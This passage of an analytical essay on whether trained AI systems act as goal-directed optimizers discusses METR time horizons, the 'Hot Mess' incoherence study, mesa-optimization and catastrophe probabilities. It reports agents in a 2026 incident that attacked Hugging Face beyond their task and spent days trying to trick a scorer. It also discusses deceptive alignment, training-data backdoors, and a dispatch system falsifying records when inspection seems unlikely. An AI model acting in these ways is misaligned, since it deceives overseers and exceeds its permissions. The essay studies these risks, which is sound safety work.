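"Optimality" is ambiguous in the same way as "optimization power". Training made the imagined model good at predicting ordinary text. Veedrac assumes that this also gave it "a small sliver of general optimality", enough to produce answers far better than any it was trained on. He calls it "pure coincidence" that one such answer is a self-improving agent. If Millidge's account of amortised optimization is right, we should instead expect the model to imitate what people would have written. Veedrac's assumption is more plausible for models that developers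 have also trained on whether their answers work.

The step from a script to a self-improving swarm is the weakest part of the story. Every stage needs working code, and the essay acknowledges that errors in code accumulate, but it argues that only one branch has to survive. More branches would improve the odds if they failed independently. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake, in which case adding branches wouldn't help.

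Veedrac describes the model as estimating what the script would do and whether it could work. The model in the story therefore has some foresight, even though it has no lasting goals of its own.

### How long the systems keep going

Steering matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any unrepaired mistake makes the task fail. An agent that repairs no mistakes finishes about 37% of its attempts (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it finishes about 90%.

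METR measures this kind of ability with a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses length as the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the horizon, and k controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With an invented k of 1 and a horizon of 16 hours, a model would succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

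In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its measurement, and reported horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a reported horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It also lacks the capacity to test every model and skips some releases. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

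A 16-hour horizon means that a model completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, not that it can be left alone for that long. Long horizons are good evidence that systems can get past obstacles, but because the tester supplies the goal, they don't show whether a system has a target that would persist without a task.

Some of this ability remains when a model can't reason in writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, when it answers without written reasoning. An earlier forecast based on the same tasks was that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, and they differ from METR's. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume the component contributes only quick guesses while the loop does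 all the difficult work.

### Apparent aims in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

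Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed. Their written reasoning was mostly about getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They soon worked out the answers by a forbidden shortcut, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained that way. Hundreds of them spent days trying to trick this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Like the versions of o3 whose behaviour changed with their beliefs about a grader, these agents seem to have acted on what they expected the scorer to reward.

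Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
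| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The effort also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent gave out hundreds of assignments and pursued three broad ways of tricking the scorer. When one approach stalled, agents worked on the others. The group therefore fits Flint's definition at least as well as any single agent does, even though it had no central program.

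Other details look less like the steady pursuit of one goal. Agents often attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding something useful, with no clear idea how it would help them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a third agent objected.

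The evidence about motives has several weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and did not have time to check the classification in detail. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasons may also differ from what caused its behaviour. The agents may have treated requests from one another as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message boards or taken part in the intrusion, so they can't show how the rest of the tens of thousands of agents behaved.

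### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Before agents worked together on this scale, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned whether very capable AI would pursue anything so steadily. He argued that the usual fear of a paperclip maximizer assumes an AI that is "supercoherent", while people, the most intelligent creatures known, are a "hot mess" with inconsistent and changing objectives. He later tested the idea with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which divides a model's error into two parts:

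error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error.

If the delivery agent is always 10 minutes late, its average squared error is 100, and all of it is bias. If it is 10 minutes early half the time and 10 minutes late the other half, the error is again 100, but all of it is variance. If it is 8 minutes late on average with a standard deviation of 6, the error is 64 + 36 = 100, and its error-incoherence is 0.36.

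For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a probability-based version, in which the error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Suppose there are two options. A model that assigns the right one a probability of 30% every time has an error of 1.20, all of it bias. A model that alternates between 90% and 10% has the same error, but 0.51 of it is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.42.

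The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and saying how the model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk, such as being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

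*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish that paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by average reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual for that question were considerably more incoherent but similarly accurate. This comparison controls for differences between questions, but an attempt might still run long because the model has already become confused. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not seem to produce inconsistency by itself.

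The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest group, though the latter trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that greater intelligence at least doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. Part of his evidence is a survey in which people rated more intelligent animals, people, organizations and AI models as less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about error-incoherence, because people were judging coherence in the everyday sense.

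RobertM's more important objection is that the measure is a proportion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores as almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would still be much better than the reverse, because the bad behaviour would be less consistent across copies and over time. The team agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, the consistency of errors across samples.

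Agents with the same aim can also produce inconsistent results. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent studied the scorer, another tried to alter its transcript and a third looked for passwords. Scoring these attempts by their distance from the intended solution could show a lot of variance, even though most of the agents seem to have had the same aim. A system may look erratic because it keeps looking for new ways around an obstacle. To measure how consistent its aim is, researchers would have to compare what its actions were meant to achieve.

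### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built a controlled case. They wrote an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. They trained transformers of various sizes to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, then let each model run on its own predictions from new starting points. With increasing size, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

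RobertM replied that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else, so the result is almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. This objection is fair, because every training example led toward the correct point and the models had no reason to acquire another target. The training also supplied the optimizer's own positions at every step, so the models never had to continue from a position their own mistakes had produced. Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives models that practice, which should improve their ability to recover.

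### Are optimizers too rare to arise?

To explain why incoherence might be common, Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its present state determines what comes next, perhaps with some randomness. They claim that systems which optimize a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. In the same way, a point chosen at random in a square will almost surely miss any particular line. They infer that nobody should expect AI systems to act as optimizers without considerable effort, or expect training them to do so to be easier than training in other properties.

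Training doesn't draw systems at random, so it can reach rare ones. The claim about rarity may be true under some measure, though the space of all dynamical systems has no single natural one. In the toy network from the beginning, the only perfect weight was 3, a single point on the line, which has measure zero. Gradient descent still approached it step by step. It didn't need to reach exactly 3, because 2.999 works nearly as well, and the weights that close to 3 form an interval with positive measure. Similarly, the catastrophe argument requires only systems that steer well enough, not perfect optimizers of a fixed loss.

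RobertM quoted a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which noted that systems able to do arithmetic or produce grammatical English also have measure zero. If rarity prevented training from finding such systems, language models could not exist. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this and called it the point of the argument, since developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. Rarity therefore gives no special reason to doubt that training can produce optimizers. It is still an empirical question whether a model learns to pursue an objective reliably before or after it learns the right one, and the experiment with the imitated optimizer answers that for only one artificial task.

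The answer for a complete agent also depends on what developers put around the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, but expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. A checker can make a system more reliable by rejecting random failures, but it can't remove mistakes it shares with the model. In the sampling example, the script almost never failed to find a program when given a thousand attempts, and nearly every remaining failure was a wrong program that the checker had accepted. Hägele and colleagues similarly worry that if the training objective misstates what developers want, the resulting bias will dominate as more capable models make fewer errors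 of other kinds.

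## Which dangers depend on the system doing its own search

How much harm a mistaken score can do depends partly on the system that learned from it. Suppose the delivery firm trains its dispatch system to keep recorded delays low, but the clock that records them has a fault that sometimes makes a late van look punctual. The trained system now favours low recorded delays over prompt deliveries. It might be any of the following:

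- An artifact that stores good responses. A network maps each situation directly to an instruction for the driver, without comparing alternatives.
- A narrow planner. It compares routes by their predicted recorded delay, but routes are all it can vary.
- A general planner with an unintended target. It has a model of the roads, the clock, the staff and its own situation, and it considers any action that might lower the recorded delay.
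- A non-searching model inside a searching scaffold. The model only suggests instructions. A script collects many suggestions, uses a simulator to predict the recorded delay for each, and carries out the best one, much like the script that requested 100 programs.

On an ordinary day, all four might send the vans on the same routes. The catastrophe argument requires systems that also find new strategies in unfamiliar settings, gain resources, resist correction, hide their intentions and recover when something blocks them. Each of these behaviors can come from comparing options by their consequences, but some can also come from trained habits.

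### What habits can and can't reproduce

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current neural networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. She probably can't search a tree of moves in that time, so she relies on heuristics, many of which she formed in earlier games where she had time to calculate. Her move may still surprise her opponent. Similarly, a dispatch network with stored responses could exploit the faulty clock if doing so had earned rewards in training, but it couldn't check whether some untried action would exploit the clock better.

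The narrow planner can find routes that nobody has thought of, including one that takes every van past the faulty clock. It can't persuade a clerk to alter the records, because its options don't include interacting with clerks. But the planner may be part of a larger system that sets its destinations and costs. That system could misuse even a harmless planner, so the more important question is how it chooses those destinations and costs.

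A system can gain resources without planning to. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which have no apparent internal representation of a target but still achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. A tree takes light and water from its neighbours because natural selection favoured trees that did. The agent that gathered keys it had no use for shows that training can have a similar effect. However, the tree and the agent gather only the kinds of resource that were useful in the past. A general planner could notice that money would help, even if it had never been rewarded for having any.

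Training could also produce a habit of resisting correction. Suppose supervisors sometimes stopped vans for inspection during training, and the delays lowered the reward. Gradient descent would then strengthen the network's tendency to give instructions that kept drivers away from supervisors, even though the network didn't predict being corrected. But that habit wouldn't protect the network from retraining scheduled for next week. To resist retraining, a system would need to have learned a response to signs of it, or predict that retraining would interfere with its target.

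Hiding intentions is the hardest step to produce by habit alone, at least in the form that most worries researchers. Hubinger uses "deceptive alignment" for a case that meets five conditions, which Demski summarizes in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*:

1. The trained system contains an optimizer.
2. Its objective differs from the training objective.
3. That objective extends across many rounds of training.
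4. The system understands the training process and its own place in it.
5. It cooperates with training in order to preserve its objective.

Other kinds of concealment don't require the system to plan. Demski thought that the language model GPT-3 was almost certainly hiding some of its ability. If a prompt contained spelling mistakes, he expected the model to continue with more of them, even though it could spell, because training had rewarded it for imitating human text instead of giving the most useful answer. He also argued that a suitable training process could make a network behave normally on almost all inputs and harmfully on a few others. A reader pointed out that attackers can already do this by planting examples in the training data. A network trained this way could pass ordinary tests and then behave very differently when an input contained the trigger, though the plan would be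 the attacker's and not the network's.

Recovering after obstacles requires the least, since even a thermostat can do it with feedback alone.

The table applies this reasoning to the four cases. Its entries are judgements, not experimental results. "Comparison" means comparing options by their predicted consequences.

| Step | Stored responses | Narrow planner | General planner with an unintended target | Non-searching model in a searching scaffold | Is comparison needed? |
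|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New strategies in unfamiliar settings | Only where learned patterns happen to carry over | Yes, but only new routes | Yes, using any action whose effects it can predict | Yes, if the model suggests one and the simulator judges it correctly | Usually, though a learned rule can adapt in limited ways |
| Gaining resources as a means | Only kinds like those that paid off in training | Only those its task includes, such as fuel | Yes, whenever it predicts that they would help | Yes, if the script scores results over a long enough period | Not for a habit, but usually for an unfamiliar resource |
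| Resisting correction | Possible as a habit | Unlikely, except that it would drive round a roadblock | Yes, if it predicts that correction would hinder its target | Possible, if suggestions that avoid correction get better scores | Not for a habit, but usually for an unfamiliar form of correction |
| Hiding intentions | It can conceal behaviour, but has no plan to conceal | Unlikely, because its model doesn't include observers | Yes, if it understands that people are testing it | Possible, though the script's records may reveal it | Not for concealment, but usually for adapting it to a new observer |
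| Recovering after obstacles | Only from kinds it has learned to handle | Yes, on the road | Yes, in many settings | Yes, if the script reports failures and asks again | No, feedback can be enough |

The general planner is the only case with a "yes" in every row, which is why the classic argument concentrates on it. The scaffold has one in almost every row, and people can build a scaffold around a model that doesn't plan. The scaffold's search is easier to limit than the planner's, because a programmer can read the script and change how it scores suggestions. But the model's tendencies can still affect the outcome, because they determine which suggestions the script receives.

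### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In 2020, Demski proposed the terms "mesa-searcher" and "mesa-controller" to distinguish searching from steering in trained systems. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively toward an objective, whether by search, thermostat-like feedback or memorized strategies. An effective mesa-searcher is therefore also a mesa-controller.

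Researchers have tended to worry less about controllers that don't search, because it is hard to see why a network would memorize excellent strategies for an objective that nobody trained it on. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski answers that realistic networks compress what they learn instead of storing a table of responses. A compressed strategy can work on every training example and still produce the wrong behaviour on other inputs. He adds that it would probably include behaviour like gaining resources, because effective strategies often do.

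A controller could even behave deceptively without listing any options. Suppose the dispatch system can falsify an arrival time. With invented numbers, it gains 10 points if nobody notices and loses 90 if an inspector does. If q is the chance of an inspection, falsifying pays when

(1 − q) × 10 > q × 90

which means when q is below 10%. A planner could calculate this each time. A controller could simply have learned to falsify whenever an inspection looks less than 10% likely. As long as the penalty stays the same, an outsider who saw only their behaviour couldn't distinguish the two.

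If the firm raises the penalty to 990 points, the threshold drops to 1%. When q is 5%, a planner that knows about the change stops falsifying, while a controller with a fixed rule continues, which makes it harder to deter but easier to catch. A controller that had learned a formula including the penalty would also adapt, still without searching. Demski mentions this possibility, in which a system stores knowledge of its goal separately from knowledge of the world and combines the two by direct calculation, as someone finds the lowest point of a curve with calculus. He thinks such a system already has a critical ingredient for deception, because training could improve its score by teaching it more about the world, including the training process, while leaving its goal uncorrected.

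Demski also doubts that anyone can say exactly where search ends. He describes a continuum from brute-force search, through search guided by heuristics and methods that repeatedly improve an estimate, to calculus, decision trees and lookup tables. He would include all of them in the problem of inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. His main argument is that an equally effective searcher and controller are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same.

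That is correct if "equally effective" covers every situation the two systems will meet. But testers see only some of those situations, and systems that match in every test can differ in a new situation, as the change of penalty shows. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding what we should care about than for predicting what a given system will do.

Some controllers could handle new situations by learning after their training ends. In the 2020 discussion, Demski considered reports of reinforcement-learning agents whose performance continued to improve after researchers froze their weights. He called such systems mesa-learners, and gave an example about weather that shows how gradually the ability could arise. Suppose a frozen network estimates the chance that a rainy day will follow another as

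(rainy days followed by rain + 1) ÷ (rainy days so far + 2)

With no observations, it estimates 50%. After ten rainy days, eight of them followed by rain, it estimates 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Its predictions get better although the formula stays the same. If the weather sometimes alternates, sometimes repeats a longer pattern and sometimes switches to a new pattern, a network that predicts well in all these conditions starts to resemble a general learning algorithm.

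At first, Demski took the reports as significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common. Critics replied that the agents were solving simple problems in which they had to try several options and then keep to the best. They argued that a network that uses its observations to choose its next action is no more surprising than one that plays Pong by looking at the ball. Demski then revised his post to say that the reports gave only a little evidence, though he still considered inner alignment problems more likely than he had before.

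Such learning may also be specialized. One participant mentioned Dactyl, a system that controls a robotic hand. It adapts to hands with different properties much faster than its training algorithm could, but the same network would be useless for playing a video game.

Richard Ngo objected that the definition of a mesa-controller includes any highly competent policy. Demski accepted this and proposed excluding totally myopic systems, roughly those that consider nothing beyond the present answer. A question-answering system like this could give bad answers, but it wouldn't systematically steer the world in one direction. He wasn't sure how to define total myopia exactly.

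Demski also gave a reason to expect less danger from controllers that don't represent an objective. If the dispatch network has only learned to keep drivers away from supervisors, there is little reason to expect it also to falsify records, gather money and mislead testers in pursuit of the same aim. A represented objective would connect these behaviours. He therefore suggested that representing values explicitly may be a more useful criterion than search, although he still wanted to prevent dangerous control of any kind. In *Selection vs Control*, he had already suggested that a system without search could be severely misaligned but could not explicitly plan a betrayal. He warned that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to make such statements with confidence.

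### Three views of what matters

Filan holds that a system's internals matter because they determine what it will do in new situations. He imagines a developer who uses reinforcement learning to select a controller. The developer doesn't know that the controller chooses its actions by optimizing a measure that has so far been closely related to the reward. Filan would be wary of deploying it because it might bring about strange and unwelcome outcomes. He wants a definition of optimization that someone could apply to an algorithm without running it, since one purpose of such a definition is to avoid running dangerous systems.

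Hubinger takes a similar approach. In an interview on AXRP (2021), he called his definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives. Someone who takes that stance explains a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it when this helps predict what it does.

A system's internals are the best evidence about situations that nobody can safely test, but only someone who understands them well enough can tell from them what the system will do. Filan later wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had found the kind of definition he wanted. A reader of *Selection vs Control* observed that a network's neurons aren't labelled as parts of its world model or its planning algorithm, and that several descriptions of the same neurons may be useful. A planning mechanism can also be present without determining the output, as in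 the chess network that discarded its own solutions.

On another view, the danger comes from robust steering, however a system produces it. This is a reading of Flint and Yudkowsky, neither of whom states it in quite these terms. Flint's definition doesn't require internal search, and he thinks the systems that meet it deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. These systems include trees, but not a network that only identifies faces. Yudkowsky's account of "wanting" is also about behaviour.

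One of Filan's readers supported this view with the example of a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on only in a limited range of circumstances, but the superintelligent one would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it. Another reader asked how to count circumstances, since a boulder can outperform a human at some tasks in most of the conditions it is likely to meet. The range has to include intelligent opposition to be useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, and testers can't try every form of opposition.

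People are a good reason to take this view seriously. As far as anyone knows, no part of the brain encodes a single objective that the rest of the brain maximizes. People might therefore not qualify as mesa-optimizers under the strict definition, yet they can pursue dangerous projects for decades. A safety test that checked only for a clearly defined search algorithm might miss a system that could do the same.

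These two views conflict less than they seem to. The harm comes from what a system does, so we ultimately need to prevent the steering. Knowing the system's internals helps us predict whether the steering will continue in conditions we haven't tried. The internals also affect which remedies are possible. If a system has one general search with a replaceable goal, developers might correct it by changing the goal, but if its steering comes from thousands of interacting habits, there may be no single place to make the correction.

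On a third view, the risk is real but people should be less confident in the catastrophe argument, because it relies on the empirical assumption that strong training leads to strong steering. Hubinger and colleagues support part of this view when they warn that mesa-optimizers would be hard to identify. Grace describes what the world might look like if the assumption were false. AI systems would try to make Walmart profitable, direct traffic or win elections. They would make strategic plans and forecasts, but they wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way. She also suggests that customers may prefer such systems, since employers often want staff who predictably follow rules more than staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

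Grace offers this only as a possibility. Companies also want agents that can work for long periods and get past obstacles, and the Hugging Face incident showed that such agents can pursue an apparent aim in ways their developers did not authorize. The premise is empirical, so observations could raise its probability as well as lower it.

### How much a separate premise changes the result

Hubinger and colleagues ask when trained models will be optimizers and, separately, what objectives those optimizers will have. Someone who argues from the strength of training may use a single premise to answer both questions. The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration only.

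Suppose a reader gives a probability of 90% to the claim that strong training will produce models that steer well toward seriously unintended targets. She thinks that such models would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 50%. For her, the argument then gives a probability of

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

She next considers the two parts of the claim separately:

- A: strong training will produce models that steer well in unfamiliar situations.
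- B: strong training will leave models with seriously unintended targets or tendencies.

After looking at the evidence, she gives each a probability of 60%. If A and B are independent, the result is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

Her figure dropped because she examined A and found less support for it than she had assumed. Separating the claims did not cause the drop by itself. The probability that both claims are true can't exceed the probability of either one, so her original 90% committed her to at least 90% for each.

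The calculation also treats A and B as unrelated, which is probably wrong. Grace gives two reasons why a trained system's values might differ from the intended ones. One is ordinary error from learning from limited examples, which she thinks could leave only a very small difference. The other is that training might accidentally produce a mesa-optimizer that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could be almost anything. If she is right, seriously unintended targets are much more likely in a world where training produces capable optimizers.

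Suppose B has a probability of 90% if A is true and 15% if A is false. Its overall probability is still 60%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. But the result becomes

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27

The correlation restores 9 of the 27 percentage points lost. If B were certain whenever A was true, the result would be 30%. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for correlation between premises. People who treat every premise as independent can make almost any argument look weak by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even if the first step would make all the others nearly certain.

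Catastrophe could also happen if A is false. Developers might build searching scaffolds around models that don't steer well alone, or give important jobs to systems with harmful habits. A 10% chance of catastrophe in that case would add 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points, to the argument's probability, for a total of 31%.

Real estimates vary far more than these. In the discussion of Demski's 2020 post, two participants gave estimates that both said they were making up. One gave a roughly 85% chance that inner alignment problems would be practically unsolvable within about 40 years. The other gave about a 90% chance that there would be no such problems or that researchers could fix them in that time. The second estimate covered only neural networks and failures to do what a single user intends.

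Correlation also makes evidence about A more valuable. If researchers established A, that strong training produces models that steer well in unfamiliar situations, the reader's probability for B would rise from 60% to 90%, and her probability of catastrophe would rise from 31% to 45%, the figure she started with. If they ruled A out, her probability of catastrophe would fall to 10%.
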